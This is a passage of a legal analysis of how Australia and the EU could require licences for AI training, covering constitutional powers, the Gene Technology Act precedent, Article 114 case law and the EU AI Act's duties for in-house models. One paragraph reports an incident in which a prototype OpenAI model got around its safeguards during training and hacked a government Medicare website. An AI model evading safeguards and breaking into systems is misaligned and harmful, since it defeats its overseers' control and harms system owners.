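Section 51(v) covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". The High Court extended it to radio in *R v Brislan* (1935) and later to television, and lawyers generally accept that it extends to the internet. Most people use AI over the internet, so this power looks like a natural basis for an AI law.

The communications power works well for regulating deployment. Parliament could use it to set rules for any chatbot that people reach over a network, whether or not its provider is a company. Training is harder to regulate this way because the chips in a data centre exchange data as parts of one machine, and nobody is using a communications service in the ordinary sense. Collecting training data from websites does use such a service, so Parliament could regulate the collection, but the connection to the service ends once the data is on the developer's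 own disks.

Each head of power also includes an incidental power to control matters outside its subject where this is needed to make the main power effective. In *Herald and Weekly Times v Commonwealth* (1966), for example, the High Court let Parliament restrict the ownership of television stations. A government could argue that it may regulate training because training determines what an AI service will later transmit, but the same argument would let Parliament regulate the writing of a novel because the author might email it, and the Court is unlikely to accept that. The argument fails completely for a model that its developer never connects to a public network.

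By contrast, if volunteers train a model by pooling machines in their own homes, the machines have to exchange updates over the internet throughout the run. A law against using an internet service to carry on an unlicensed training run would regulate the use of the service directly. Federal criminal law already has offences of this form, such as using a phone or internet service to menace or harass someone. The communications power is therefore most useful for regulating these volunteers, the one kind of developer that the corporations power does not cover.

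### Territories, and powers borrowed from the states

Section 122 lets Parliament make laws for the government of any territory, without limiting them to listed subjects. Parliament could therefore require anyone who trains an AI model in the Northern Territory or the Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, to hold a licence. The employment act of 2005 used this power alongside the corporations power. It covered anyone who employed people for an activity in a territory, according to the official summary of issues in the High Court of Australia's *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006). A developer in Canberra could avoid a licensing law based only on this power by training in New South Wales, a few minutes' drive away.

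State parliaments can fill the remaining gaps by referring matters to the federal parliament under section 51(xxxvii). The resulting federal law applies in every state that refers the matter or adopts the law. After the *Incorporation Case* and further litigation, the states referred enough power to support the national Corporations Act of 2001.

Referral achieves national coverage only if every state consents. All the states except Western Australia agreed to bring unincorporated employers into the national employment system. A sole trader in Perth therefore still comes under state employment law, while one in Sydney comes under federal law. An AI statute that relied on referral could have a similar gap, and volunteers training a model could move to a state outside the scheme more easily than a shop could.

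### Genes as a precedent

The Gene Technology Act 2000 shows that Parliament can license laboratory work despite having no power over science. The Act forbids people to "deal with" a genetically modified organism except in the ways it permits. Dealing includes experimenting with, making, growing, importing and transporting the organism, so the law applies long before anyone sells a product. In aggravated cases, unlicensed dealing carries a penalty of up to five years in prison.

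The Act regulates laboratory work according to its risk. Some very safe work is exempt. Other low-risk work can go ahead in suitable facilities after an institution's biosafety committee has assessed it, with notice to the Gene Technology Regulator, a federal official. Riskier work needs a licence from the Regulator even if the organism never leaves the laboratory, and an intentional release into the environment needs the Regulator's separate approval. A similar AI law could exempt small training runs, require notice of larger ones, and require one licence for frontier runs and another for release.

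Parliament based the Act on several constitutional powers, including those over corporations and over interstate and overseas trade. The Act specifies how far it applies under these powers, which avoids the mistake that defeated the pipe prosecution in 1971. Each state then agreed to pass a matching law for people whom federal power might not cover, such as a scientist working alone, and to let the same Regulator administer it. A national licence for training could use this structure with little change.

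State laws that match federal law tend to drift from it, because each state has to keep up with federal amendments. Queensland copied the federal rules at first, then replaced its act in 2016 with one that adopts the federal law directly. AI training would also be harder for a regulator to recognise than a modified organism, because ordinary computers can train a model, and a developer might need no special facility if enough people pooled their machines.

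Parliament went further with human embryos. In 2002, under an agreement between the federal and state governments, it passed two acts that applied whether or not anything was sold. The Prohibition of Human Cloning Act made it a crime to create a human clone, and the Research Involving Human Embryos Act required researchers to get a licence before using spare embryos from fertility treatment. These acts are a better precedent than the Gene Technology Act for banning some kinds of training outright, though not for a system of graded permission.

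The embryo laws also show that a state can decline to follow a federal change. In 2006 the federal parliament began to allow licensed research on some cloned embryos, and most states followed. Western Australia's parliament rejected the change in 2008, so researchers there faced state rules that no longer matched the federal ones. With AI, the greater worry would be a state choosing looser rules, rather than stricter ones, in the hope of attracting developers.

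### What the government has proposed

Until recently, Australian policy on AI concentrated on uses. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models included in the list of such uses, according to the Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024). The government chose a lighter approach in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, which favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, every organisation that develops or uses AI is responsible for identifying and responding to harms.

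The Australian Government (2026) repeated in its reply to the Senate committee that established laws would remain the foundation of AI regulation. It was also funding an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and advise ministers, but said the institute "will not be a regulator".

The approach changed on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers responsible for technology, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI (*AI in Australia's interests*). They expected Parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027. They promised one framework for large data centres and AI training, though most of the detail concerned the data centres. On the same day the government set up an Office of AI, whose tasks include helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. A list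 of consumer safety priorities followed on 20 July, and on 20 August Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to review whether existing laws are adequate, Baker McKenzie reports.

By then an incident had occurred that would make training itself a political issue, although the government did not yet know about it. In June a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked into an Australian government website that held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reported the breach about three months later, in an email to a general public inbox (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). A law that applied only from release would not have covered the model, because it was still in training.

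In October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and requiring companies to give the security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Of the official proposals, that condition is the closest to a training licence. The committee's final report, in November, again supported conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

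On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, let independent experts evaluate their models, and quickly notify the government of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). According to So, they would also have to identify and reduce major risks and publish safety frameworks. The government has not set a date for introducing the bill (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026).

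These duties would begin before release, but none of them requires a company to ask permission to train, so they are closer to California's SB 53 than to the Gene Technology Act. The government is also trying to persuade American developers to train models in Australia, which gives it a reason to avoid a strict licence. According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, head of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain.

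The corporations power would comfortably support duties on companies, but the reach of the phrase "operating in Australia" is uncertain. It probably covers a foreign company with Australian customers, even if all its training happens abroad. It is less clear whether it covers a company that rents a data centre in Australia but has no office or customers there. It is also unclear what the drafters would do about a developer that is not a company. Incidents like the Medicare breach can also begin with a model in another country whose developer does no business in Australia, and a duty on companies operating in Australia would not apply to that developer.

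### The four developers in Australia

In Australia, unlike in the United States, the company that uses its model only in-house is as easy to regulate as the one that sells its model. Both are trading corporations, and after *Work Choices* that difference doesn't matter. If either is a foreign company, Parliament doesn't need to show that it trades. Parliament could require both to get a licence before they start the training run.

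The university is probably within federal power too. It sells nothing from its research, but the Court would look at the whole institution, and income from commercial courses, consultancy and rents would usually be enough to make it a trading corporation. If that income was very small, the university could fall outside the corporations power, though the federal government could still regulate it if it was in a territory. Otherwise, a matching state law would cover it, and the federal government could also attach conditions to its research funding.

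The volunteers are hard to regulate because they are outside the corporations power, and giving the weights away may not count as trade. Parliament could regulate their training run if they exchanged updates over the internet, if they worked in a territory, or if the states referred power or passed matching laws. It could also forbid companies to supply them with computing. A federal law that relied on these powers would probably not cover a group that met in one building in Melbourne and trained on its own machines, so Victoria's parliament would have to regulate it instead.

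## The European Union: the power to harmonise the internal market

A European Union rule on training would most likely rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of its internal market. The EU has no equivalent of Australia's corporations power, so a model that nobody will ever sell is a difficult case. The EU would have to show how regulating it would benefit trade or competition between member states.

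### What Article 114 requires

The internal market is the area in which goods, people, services and capital can move freely between the 27 member states. Under Article 114, the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can replace differing national laws with common rules. A proposal from the Commission normally passes the Council if 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it, so no single government has a veto. The article excludes taxation, so the EU could not use it to tax training as Congress might.

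The Court of Justice requires a harmonising law to genuinely improve the conditions for the internal market. The law must remove either obstacles to trade that arise from differences between national laws or appreciable distortions of competition. The obstacles need not exist yet, but they must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them.

*The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (Marušić, 2025) calls this power a functional competence, meaning it has no subject matter of its own. The EU can use it for almost any subject it can link to the internal market, which is why the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill associates it with "competence creep".

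### Ashtrays, snus and roaming charges

The Court's most important ruling against the EU on this point is *Tobacco Advertising I* (2000). A 1998 directive had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies, and Germany challenged it. The Court accepted that a ban on advertisements in newspapers and magazines might help trade, because these cross borders and a national advertising ban could keep them out. But the directive also banned advertisements on posters, in cinemas, and on the ashtrays and parasols of cafés, which did nothing to help trade in those things. The directive also did not guarantee that a magazine that obeyed the rules could circulate freely. The Court annulled the whole directive and held that the treaty gave no general power to regulate the internal market.

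The judgment allows public health to be a decisive factor in legislators' choices, as long as the law also meets the internal-market test. This gives legislators more room than Marušić's reading of the case, under which Article 114 is unavailable when a law's real purpose is something else, such as public health, and market harmonisation is only incidental. Under the judgment, an EU training law could aim openly at preventing catastrophes, but it would also need a real link to trade or competition.

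The Court has upheld most later laws under this test. *Swedish Match* (2004) concerned a ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, everywhere in the EU except Sweden. The Court accepted a complete ban as an internal-market measure because some states had already acted against such products and others were likely to follow in different ways. In *Vodafone* (2010), it upheld caps on the price of using a mobile phone abroad. High charges had put governments under pressure to act, and the Court thought they would probably impose different price controls without an EU law. In *Philip Morris* (2016) and a companion case brought by Poland, it upheld a tobacco directive that enlarged health warnings and banned flavours such as menthol.

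After these cases, the EU doesn't need much evidence of future obstacles. Marušić notes that under the Court's 2015 ruling on seal products, known as *Inuit II*, a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it and need not name the states whose rules caused the problem. National laws on training would strengthen the case for a European one. If two or three member states began to license training, or came under heavy pressure to do so, the EU could probably argue that more would follow and that their rules would conflict.

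### Factories, exports and guns

Snus, phone calls and cigarettes are things that people buy, while a training run is closer to the work of a factory. In *Titanium Dioxide* (1991), the Court held that the internal-market power covers factories too. The case concerned a directive on waste from plants that make a white pigment. The Council had adopted it under the treaty's environment article, but the Court annulled it because the internal-market article was the right one. Waste rules affect the cost of production, so different national rules would distort competition between manufacturers. EU law therefore has no counterpart to the old American rule, or the present Australian one, that separates making from trading.

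The same reasoning could apply to a company that trains a model for its own staff. If France made such companies wait months for a licence and Ireland did not, a software firm in Dublin could gain a considerable advantage over a competitor in Paris, even if neither sold access to its model.

The EU could also argue that a rule on sales would be easy to evade without a rule on in-house models. In *British American Tobacco* (2002), the Court upheld limits on tar and nicotine for all cigarettes made in the EU, including those for export outside it. The export rule did not itself help trade between member states, but the Court allowed it because exported cigarettes might be brought back illegally and undermine the limits on the European market. Model weights are easier to move than cigarettes, and a company can decide to sell an in-house model at any time.

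A law made under this power can cover activities that have no link of their own to trade. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court applied the EU's data protection directive, then based on the same treaty article, to a volunteer's website for a Swedish parish. It reasoned that the directive's reach should not depend on whether each use of data affected movement between member states.

The Court went further with firearms. After the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the EU amended its firearms directive to restrict private possession of certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic objected that the real aim was to prevent crime, but in 2019 the Court upheld the amendments under Article 114 because they updated an older directive that balanced trade in guns with public safety. The US Supreme Court had been much less willing to treat possession as a matter of commerce in *Lopez*, the case about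 a gun at a school. The European ruling would help defend rules about who may hold a dangerous model, if those rules were part of a wider law on models that people trade.

### Microbes and laboratory animals

EU legislators have regulated unsold things in laboratories before, using powers other than the internal-market power. In April 1990, the Council adopted two directives on genetic modification on the same day. It based the contained-use directive, which covered work with modified micro-organisms inside laboratories and factories, on the treaty article on the environment. It used the internal-market article for the deliberate-release directive, which covered organisms that leave containment. Their replacements, Directives 2009/41 and 2001/18, keep the same division.

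The contained-use directive appears to be evidence that Article 114 does not cover work that stays inside a laboratory. Its preamble concerns the risk of microbes escaping and spreading across frontiers, not their sale, and a model that never leaves its developer resembles a microbe in a sealed tank. The directive requires users to assess the risk, notify the authorities of their premises, and obtain consent before starting work in the two most dangerous classes.

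But the two directives are not really divided by whether a product is sold. The deliberate-release directive, an internal-market law, has a whole part on releases for purposes other than marketing, such as field trials of experimental crops. A scientist who plants a modified potato needs consent under it even if the harvest is destroyed.

Directive 2010/63 on animal experiments is an even better precedent for regulating training. It rests on Article 114 and forbids laboratories to begin a project on live animals without authorisation. According to its preamble, differences between national laws can hinder trade in products whose development involves such experiments. Companies sell the drugs developed through these experiments, though not the experiments themselves. Similarly, a company might use an in-house model to write software that it sells across Europe.

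The directive has also become less tied to products. The 1986 version mainly covered experiments done to develop and test products or to protect the natural environment. National governments dealt with other experiments in a separate resolution. The 2010 version added basic research and higher education, so a university biologist who studies mouse brains out of curiosity also needs authorisation.

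None of these directives is conclusive, because legislators chose their legal bases and the Court has repeatedly held that legislators' past practice can't change what the treaties allow. The Court has not ruled that Article 114 can support licensing basic research on animals, so a challenger to a training law could argue that the 2010 directive exceeded what Article 114 allows.

That challenger could also rely on the Court's reasoning about parasols in *Tobacco Advertising I*. An in-house model doesn't cross borders, so a rule on its training would not make it easier to sell any product in another member state. The argument about competition might fail if few companies in Europe trained frontier models for their own use. And if possible differences in cost were enough to justify harmonisation, the EU could harmonise almost any law that affects a business, from school hours to road tolls.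 The Court held in 2000 that the EU has no such general power.

The EU would probably still win a legal challenge if it regulated in-house models within a broader law on frontier models. *British American Tobacco* and the firearms case both support extending market rules to prevent gaps in them. A separate law that covered only models nobody sells would be much more vulnerable to challenge, unless member states had already begun to impose different rules on those models.

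### Hungary's case against the media law

Hungary's action to annul the European Media Freedom Act of April 2024 (case C-486/24) has given the Court a chance to reconsider these limits. The Act rests on Article 114, but it deals with matters such as the editorial independence of public broadcasters and the protection of journalists' sources.

Hungary first argues, according to a Polish text of the claim on Infor.pl, that media services are both cultural and economic, but that the Act does not regulate their economic side. The treaties let the EU support national cultural policies but not harmonise them. Hungary's argument seems weak against the Act's provisions on media mergers and state advertising, which concern markets. It is stronger against the rules on editorial independence, which deal with what happens inside a newsroom. A ruling for Hungary on those rules would help anyone challenging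 EU rules on what happens inside an AI company.

The case was still pending in January 2026, when the campaign group Liberties (2026) and academic researchers prepared an unofficial submission in defence of the Act. Liberties considers it untenable to argue that the Act violates national sovereignty. In May, *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) listed the case with neither a judgment nor an advocate general's opinion, the advice that often comes before a judgment.

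The Court may never decide this question. Viktor Orbán's government, which brought the case, lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, according to eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law. In November the EU's courts removed two other Hungarian cases, about military aid to Ukraine, at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI in *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026). If Hungary also withdraws the media case, the question will remain undecided unless another challenger raises it.

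### Scholars on the AI Act's own basis

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 and also on the treaty's data protection article. Its preamble says that some member states had already explored national rules, and that differing rules could fragment the market and reduce legal certainty for those who "develop, import or use AI systems". Marušić thinks this reasoning fits the case law on likely obstacles to trade. She doubts that the EU could also have relied on distortions of competition, because the states had not yet adopted different rules.

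Her main concern is the Act's protection of fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. She quotes Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who describe the Act as a product safety law written largely in the language of rights. She considers Article 114 a strong basis if those protections are incidental to building a market, but a weaker one if they are the Act's core aim. She still defends using Article 114 because, in digital fields, the EU now creates a regulated market while removing barriers to trade. Her article draws on work by Sybe de Vries, who sees market-building and public interests as intertwined in recent EU legislation.

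This defence works well for systems on sale but less well for in-house training, where the EU would be regulating an activity outside the market it was building. But the doubt about rights also matters less for in-house training, because a rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would be an ordinary safety rule. Article 114 requires the Commission to base its proposals on a high level of protection for health and safety.

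In 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that a harmonising law with a very wide scope but few duties could stop member states from regulating AI systems that the EU had left almost unregulated. For in-house training, a badly drafted EU law could therefore be worse than none, because it might displace national rules without replacing them.

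### Research, the environment and unanimity

A training run is also research, for which the EU has a separate competence. Article 4(3) TFEU lets the EU carry out activities in research and technology, in particular by running programmes, but this must not prevent member states from using their own competence. Articles 179 to 182 describe the programmes and the aim of a European Research Area, in which researchers, scientific knowledge and technology circulate freely. Article 182 also lets the EU adopt the measures needed to create that area. Requiring a licence to train a model would restrict research instead of helping it to circulate, so these articles are a poor basis for such a requirement.

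The EU can still attach conditions to its research money. For example, it refuses to fund the creation of human embryos solely for research, although some member states allow this. It could require safety tests from any university that trained a model with an EU grant or on a supercomputer that the EU helped pay for. The conditions would not bind developers that used neither.

The EU can regulate research under its other powers despite Article 4(3), as the directives on microbes and animals show. A challenger might argue that a general licensing requirement for AI training at universities would in effect give the EU control over national science policy, but the treaty's wording limits only the EU's research competence.

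The environment article could support rules on a data centre's electricity, water and waste. Its objectives include human health, so a lawyer could try to extend it to models that might help someone design a pathogen. But the Court chooses between legal bases by a law's main aim and content, and a law against cyberattacks or loss of control over a model would have very little to do with the environment. The contained-use directive is a useful template for a permit system, but it doesn't give the EU the power to create one for AI.

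If no other legal basis fits, Article 352 TFEU lets the EU act where action is necessary to attain one of the treaties' objectives and the treaties have not provided the power. The Community used an earlier version of the article in 1979 to protect wild birds, before the treaties mentioned the environment. Article 352 doesn't require any link to a market, so in principle it could cover all training on EU territory.

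Using Article 352 requires the consent of the European Parliament and the agreement of every government in the Council. A single government that hoped to attract AI developers could block the law. Germany's representative may vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a statute to authorise it. The EU also can't use Article 352 to enlarge its powers beyond the general framework of the treaties, as the Court held in 1996 when it advised that the Community could not use the older version to join the European Convention on Human Rights. A training law might pass that test, because the EU's objectives include promoting scientific advance and the well-being of Europeans, so the need for unanimity is the greater obstacle.

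### National security and the member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". An intelligence agency that trained a model for its own work would therefore be largely outside EU law. The position is less clear when a government says that a private company's model is a matter of national security.

The Court has not let governments escape EU law just by invoking national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that EU law applied to French rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for security purposes, because the rules imposed duties on private businesses. In March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta similarly concluded that EU telecoms law applied to Estonia's refusal to let a telecoms company use Huawei equipment. Her opinion, which does not bind the Court, would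 let Estonia exclude risky equipment only after a specific and proportionate risk assessment, according to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026). If EU law covered a private training run, a member state that stopped it on security grounds would probably have to justify its decision in the same way.

The reservation also makes it risky for the EU to present a training law as a security measure. In 2006 the Court annulled a Council decision that used the internal-market article to approve an agreement giving American border officials data on airline passengers, because the data served public security and law enforcement. Three years later the Court accepted the same article as the basis for a directive that made telecoms companies store records for the police, because the directive regulated the companies and not the police. The Court later annulled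 that directive for violating privacy, but its ruling on the legal basis stands. Duties on AI developers would resemble the duties on telecoms companies much more than an agreement between governments.

Where the EU has not legislated, a member state can regulate training on its own territory under its own constitution. It could ban large training runs or require licences for them, and it wouldn't need to prove any connection with trade. EU law would still forbid it to discriminate against developers from other member states, and would require it to justify serious restrictions on their freedom to set up a business or provide services.

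Once the EU has fully harmonised a subject, a member state has much less freedom to set its own rules on it. Under Article 114, it can ask the Commission to let it keep an existing stricter law, for reasons that include public security. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state, so a general fear of advanced AI would not qualify. A state that wants to require licences for AI training therefore has a reason to pass its law before the EU legislates on the subject.

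### The four developers in the European Union

The EU has ample power to regulate the seller. *Titanium Dioxide* supports common rules on how the seller trains its model, and *Swedish Match* supports a ban on selling a model that breaks them. The EU could also give one of its agencies the power to stop a training run. In 2014 the Court upheld a regulation under Article 114 that let the EU's financial markets authority ban certain trades in an emergency.

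To regulate a company that uses its model only internally, the EU would have to rely on distorted competition and on the risk that the company would later sell the model or lose control of it. Those arguments should succeed if the law also covers marketed models. The company's legal position in the EU is therefore closer to its position in the United States than to its position in Australia, where the legislature can regulate it because it is a company.

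Anyone in any member state will be able to download the volunteers' weights for free. If some states banned the model and others allowed it, the differences would affect every business that wanted to build on it, so the EU would have a good reason for common rules. *Lindqvist* suggests that the volunteers' lack of a commercial motive would not exempt them. The EU would find it harder to justify regulating them if they kept the weights to themselves, because they would not be supplying a product or competing with anyone.

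The university is the least certain of the four cases, as it was in the United States. The animal-experiments directive, adopted under Article 114, already requires universities to get permission for basic research on animals, and a university's model could easily lead to commercial products. But the Court has never tested the use of Article 114 to regulate basic research. If it rejected the analogy, the EU would be left with conditions on research grants or a unanimous vote under Article 352, and the university's own member state would have to regulate the training run.

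## The EU AI Act: how a duty triggered by sale reaches back into training

The AI Act probably uses less power than the EU's treaties allow. Its rules for general-purpose AI models apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, so something close to a sale triggers them. But the European Commission says some duties start with the training run, months before any customer can use the model. Lawyers dispute this, because the Act also excludes research and development before release.

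### The market trigger and the research exclusions

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the AI systems that developers build around them. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing on the market means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. AI systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Article 2(1) doesn't mention putting a model into service, which causes much of the difficulty over in-house models.

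Other provisions protect research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

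The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble, support the same reading. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, *Recital 97* states that the duties of model providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market", and Recital 25 confirms that the pre-release exclusion covers product development as well as pure science. A developer that read only these provisions could reasonably conclude that it had no duties during training.

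### Duties that begin earlier

Article 52 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land, a trade news site, explains that developers allocate computing power in advance, so the duty can arise while they are still planning the run. The provider may argue in its notice that the model is an exception, posing no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

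Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The systemic risks include those from the model's development as well as its release and use. The theft of half-trained weights could be one example of a development risk.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with "the large pre-training run", the main stage of training, according to the extract in PPC Land. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, so fine-tuning doesn't produce a new model with new deadlines. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission repeated in September 2026 that the risk duties apply from the start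 of that run until the model is retired. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind the Court of Justice.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply, is more demanding. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to continue developing the model only if they find those risks acceptable, as Pistillo notes. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

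The Code's promise about acceptable risk is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a duty to stop a training run. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, much as California lets developers write their own safety frameworks. Meta declined to sign the Code, but a provider that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 by other adequate means.

### A training run with a release date

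Suppose the seller approves a training run on 1 December 2026, starts it a month later, and plans to release the model in the EU nine months after that. The run will use slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP on the 50,000 chips described earlier. On the Commission's interpretation, the seller's main duties are as follows.

| Date | Event | What the seller owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Managers approve the computing budget | Notice to the Commission by 15 December |
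| 1 January 2027 | The main run starts | Risk assessment and mitigation, security and incident reports from now on. If the seller has signed the Code and gave notice on 15 December, it must settle its safety framework by 12 January |
| 6 January | The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing new, because the Commission already has notice |
| End of February | Fine-tuning starts | The same duties. A signatory also runs lighter tests at milestones it has set |
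| September | The seller prepares the release | A full evaluation and technical documentation. A signatory also writes a report on the model's risks for the Commission |
| 1 October | The model goes on sale in the EU | A public summary of the training data, a copyright policy, and information for firms that build on the model |

The seller could argue that it owed nothing before October, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, and in January the seller had not yet done the second. Even on this narrow view, the seller would have to keep records from the start of training, because the documentation due at release must describe how it trained the model and on what data. But a seller that left its weights unprotected until September and then secured them would have met its duties on the narrow view, though not on the Commission's.

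The Commission has the better argument on notice. A duty to report that a model *will* pass a threshold would achieve little if the developer could wait until release to report it. The Commission's position on the continuing duties in Article 55 is weaker, because Article 2(8) excludes development work in broad terms. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question, but a court could reconcile the two articles by holding that Article 2(8) protects research in general, while anyone preparing a particular model for the EU market must manage its risks from the start.

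If the seller cancels the release in June 2027 and shelves the model, it never becomes the model's provider under the definition, because it never placed the model on the market. The notice it gave in December was therefore unnecessary. If it had neglected security since January, the Commission could fine it only by treating it as the provider of a model it never placed on the market. The seller's legal duties during the first five months of training thus depended on its later decision whether to release the model.

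A developer could exploit this by dropping its European release when a test went badly. Conversely, a company might train a model with no plan to release it in Europe, then decide in August to release it there. It could argue that its two weeks for giving notice began only then, long after the main training run had ended.

### Models that stay in-house

The position is different again if the company cancels the release but lets its staff in Dublin use the model. Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal use, but Pistillo finds four ways the Act might apply to an in-house AI system.

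- The developer may put the system into service, since the definition includes supply "for own use in the Union".

- It may place the system on the market, if "commercial activity" includes using a product in one's own business, as it does in the EU's deforestation regulation.

- It may be a deployer, which is the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority, if it or its staff are in the EU.

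- It may run the system abroad and have its staff use the output in the EU.

The own-use route is the strongest because it follows the definition's wording. Pistillo himself has doubts about the market route, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave little difference between the two triggers.

All four routes concern systems, and the Act imposes few duties on most systems. Its heavier duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, which usually don't include an assistant that writes code or designs experiments. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies instead to providers of models. A lawyer who wants to use the Act to regulate in-house frontier AI effectively therefore has to show that it covers the model inside the system.

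Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model must be part of a system to use tools or act on other computers, so Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most in-house frontier models from their first internal use. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would, strangely, apply to in-house systems built on narrow models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

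The recital's next sentence complicates this argument because it lifts the model duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the sentence after that provides that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The most natural reading is that the exemption covers ordinary in-house models but not those with systemic risk.

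That makes Pistillo's conclusion reasonable, though it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but don't let recitals override them. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad exemption for researchers in recital 109. A company could use the same rule against his conclusion, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing models on the market.

Companies could also invoke the exclusion for scientific research, since a model used only to help design its successor might seem to exist solely for research and development. Pistillo replies that recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and he turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to tell them apart. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale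 production.

By analogy, making AI models more capable would be product research. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, would be science. Neither size nor purpose clearly separates the two, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is a very large project but a scientific one, and a general discovery about learning may become the basis of next year's product. EU data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Most in-house frontier models would still fail the "sole purpose" test, because staff also use them for ordinary business.

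He reconciles the provisions by reading Article 2(8) to exclude work done before a model is first used, whether inside or outside the company. First use then brings the system and its model within the Act, unless both their development and their use are purely scientific. This is a sensible reading of untidy legislation, but it gives the Commission no control over training a model that nobody has used or plans to sell.

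### What the Commission has enforced

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

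None of these is an express power to halt a training run. The Commission might try to halt one indirectly by demanding that a provider reduce a risk, but its strongest sanctions concern a model's availability on the market. These do not immediately affect a model still in training, although a developer with other products in Europe has good reason to cooperate.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal for unreleased models because outsiders may not otherwise know they exist.

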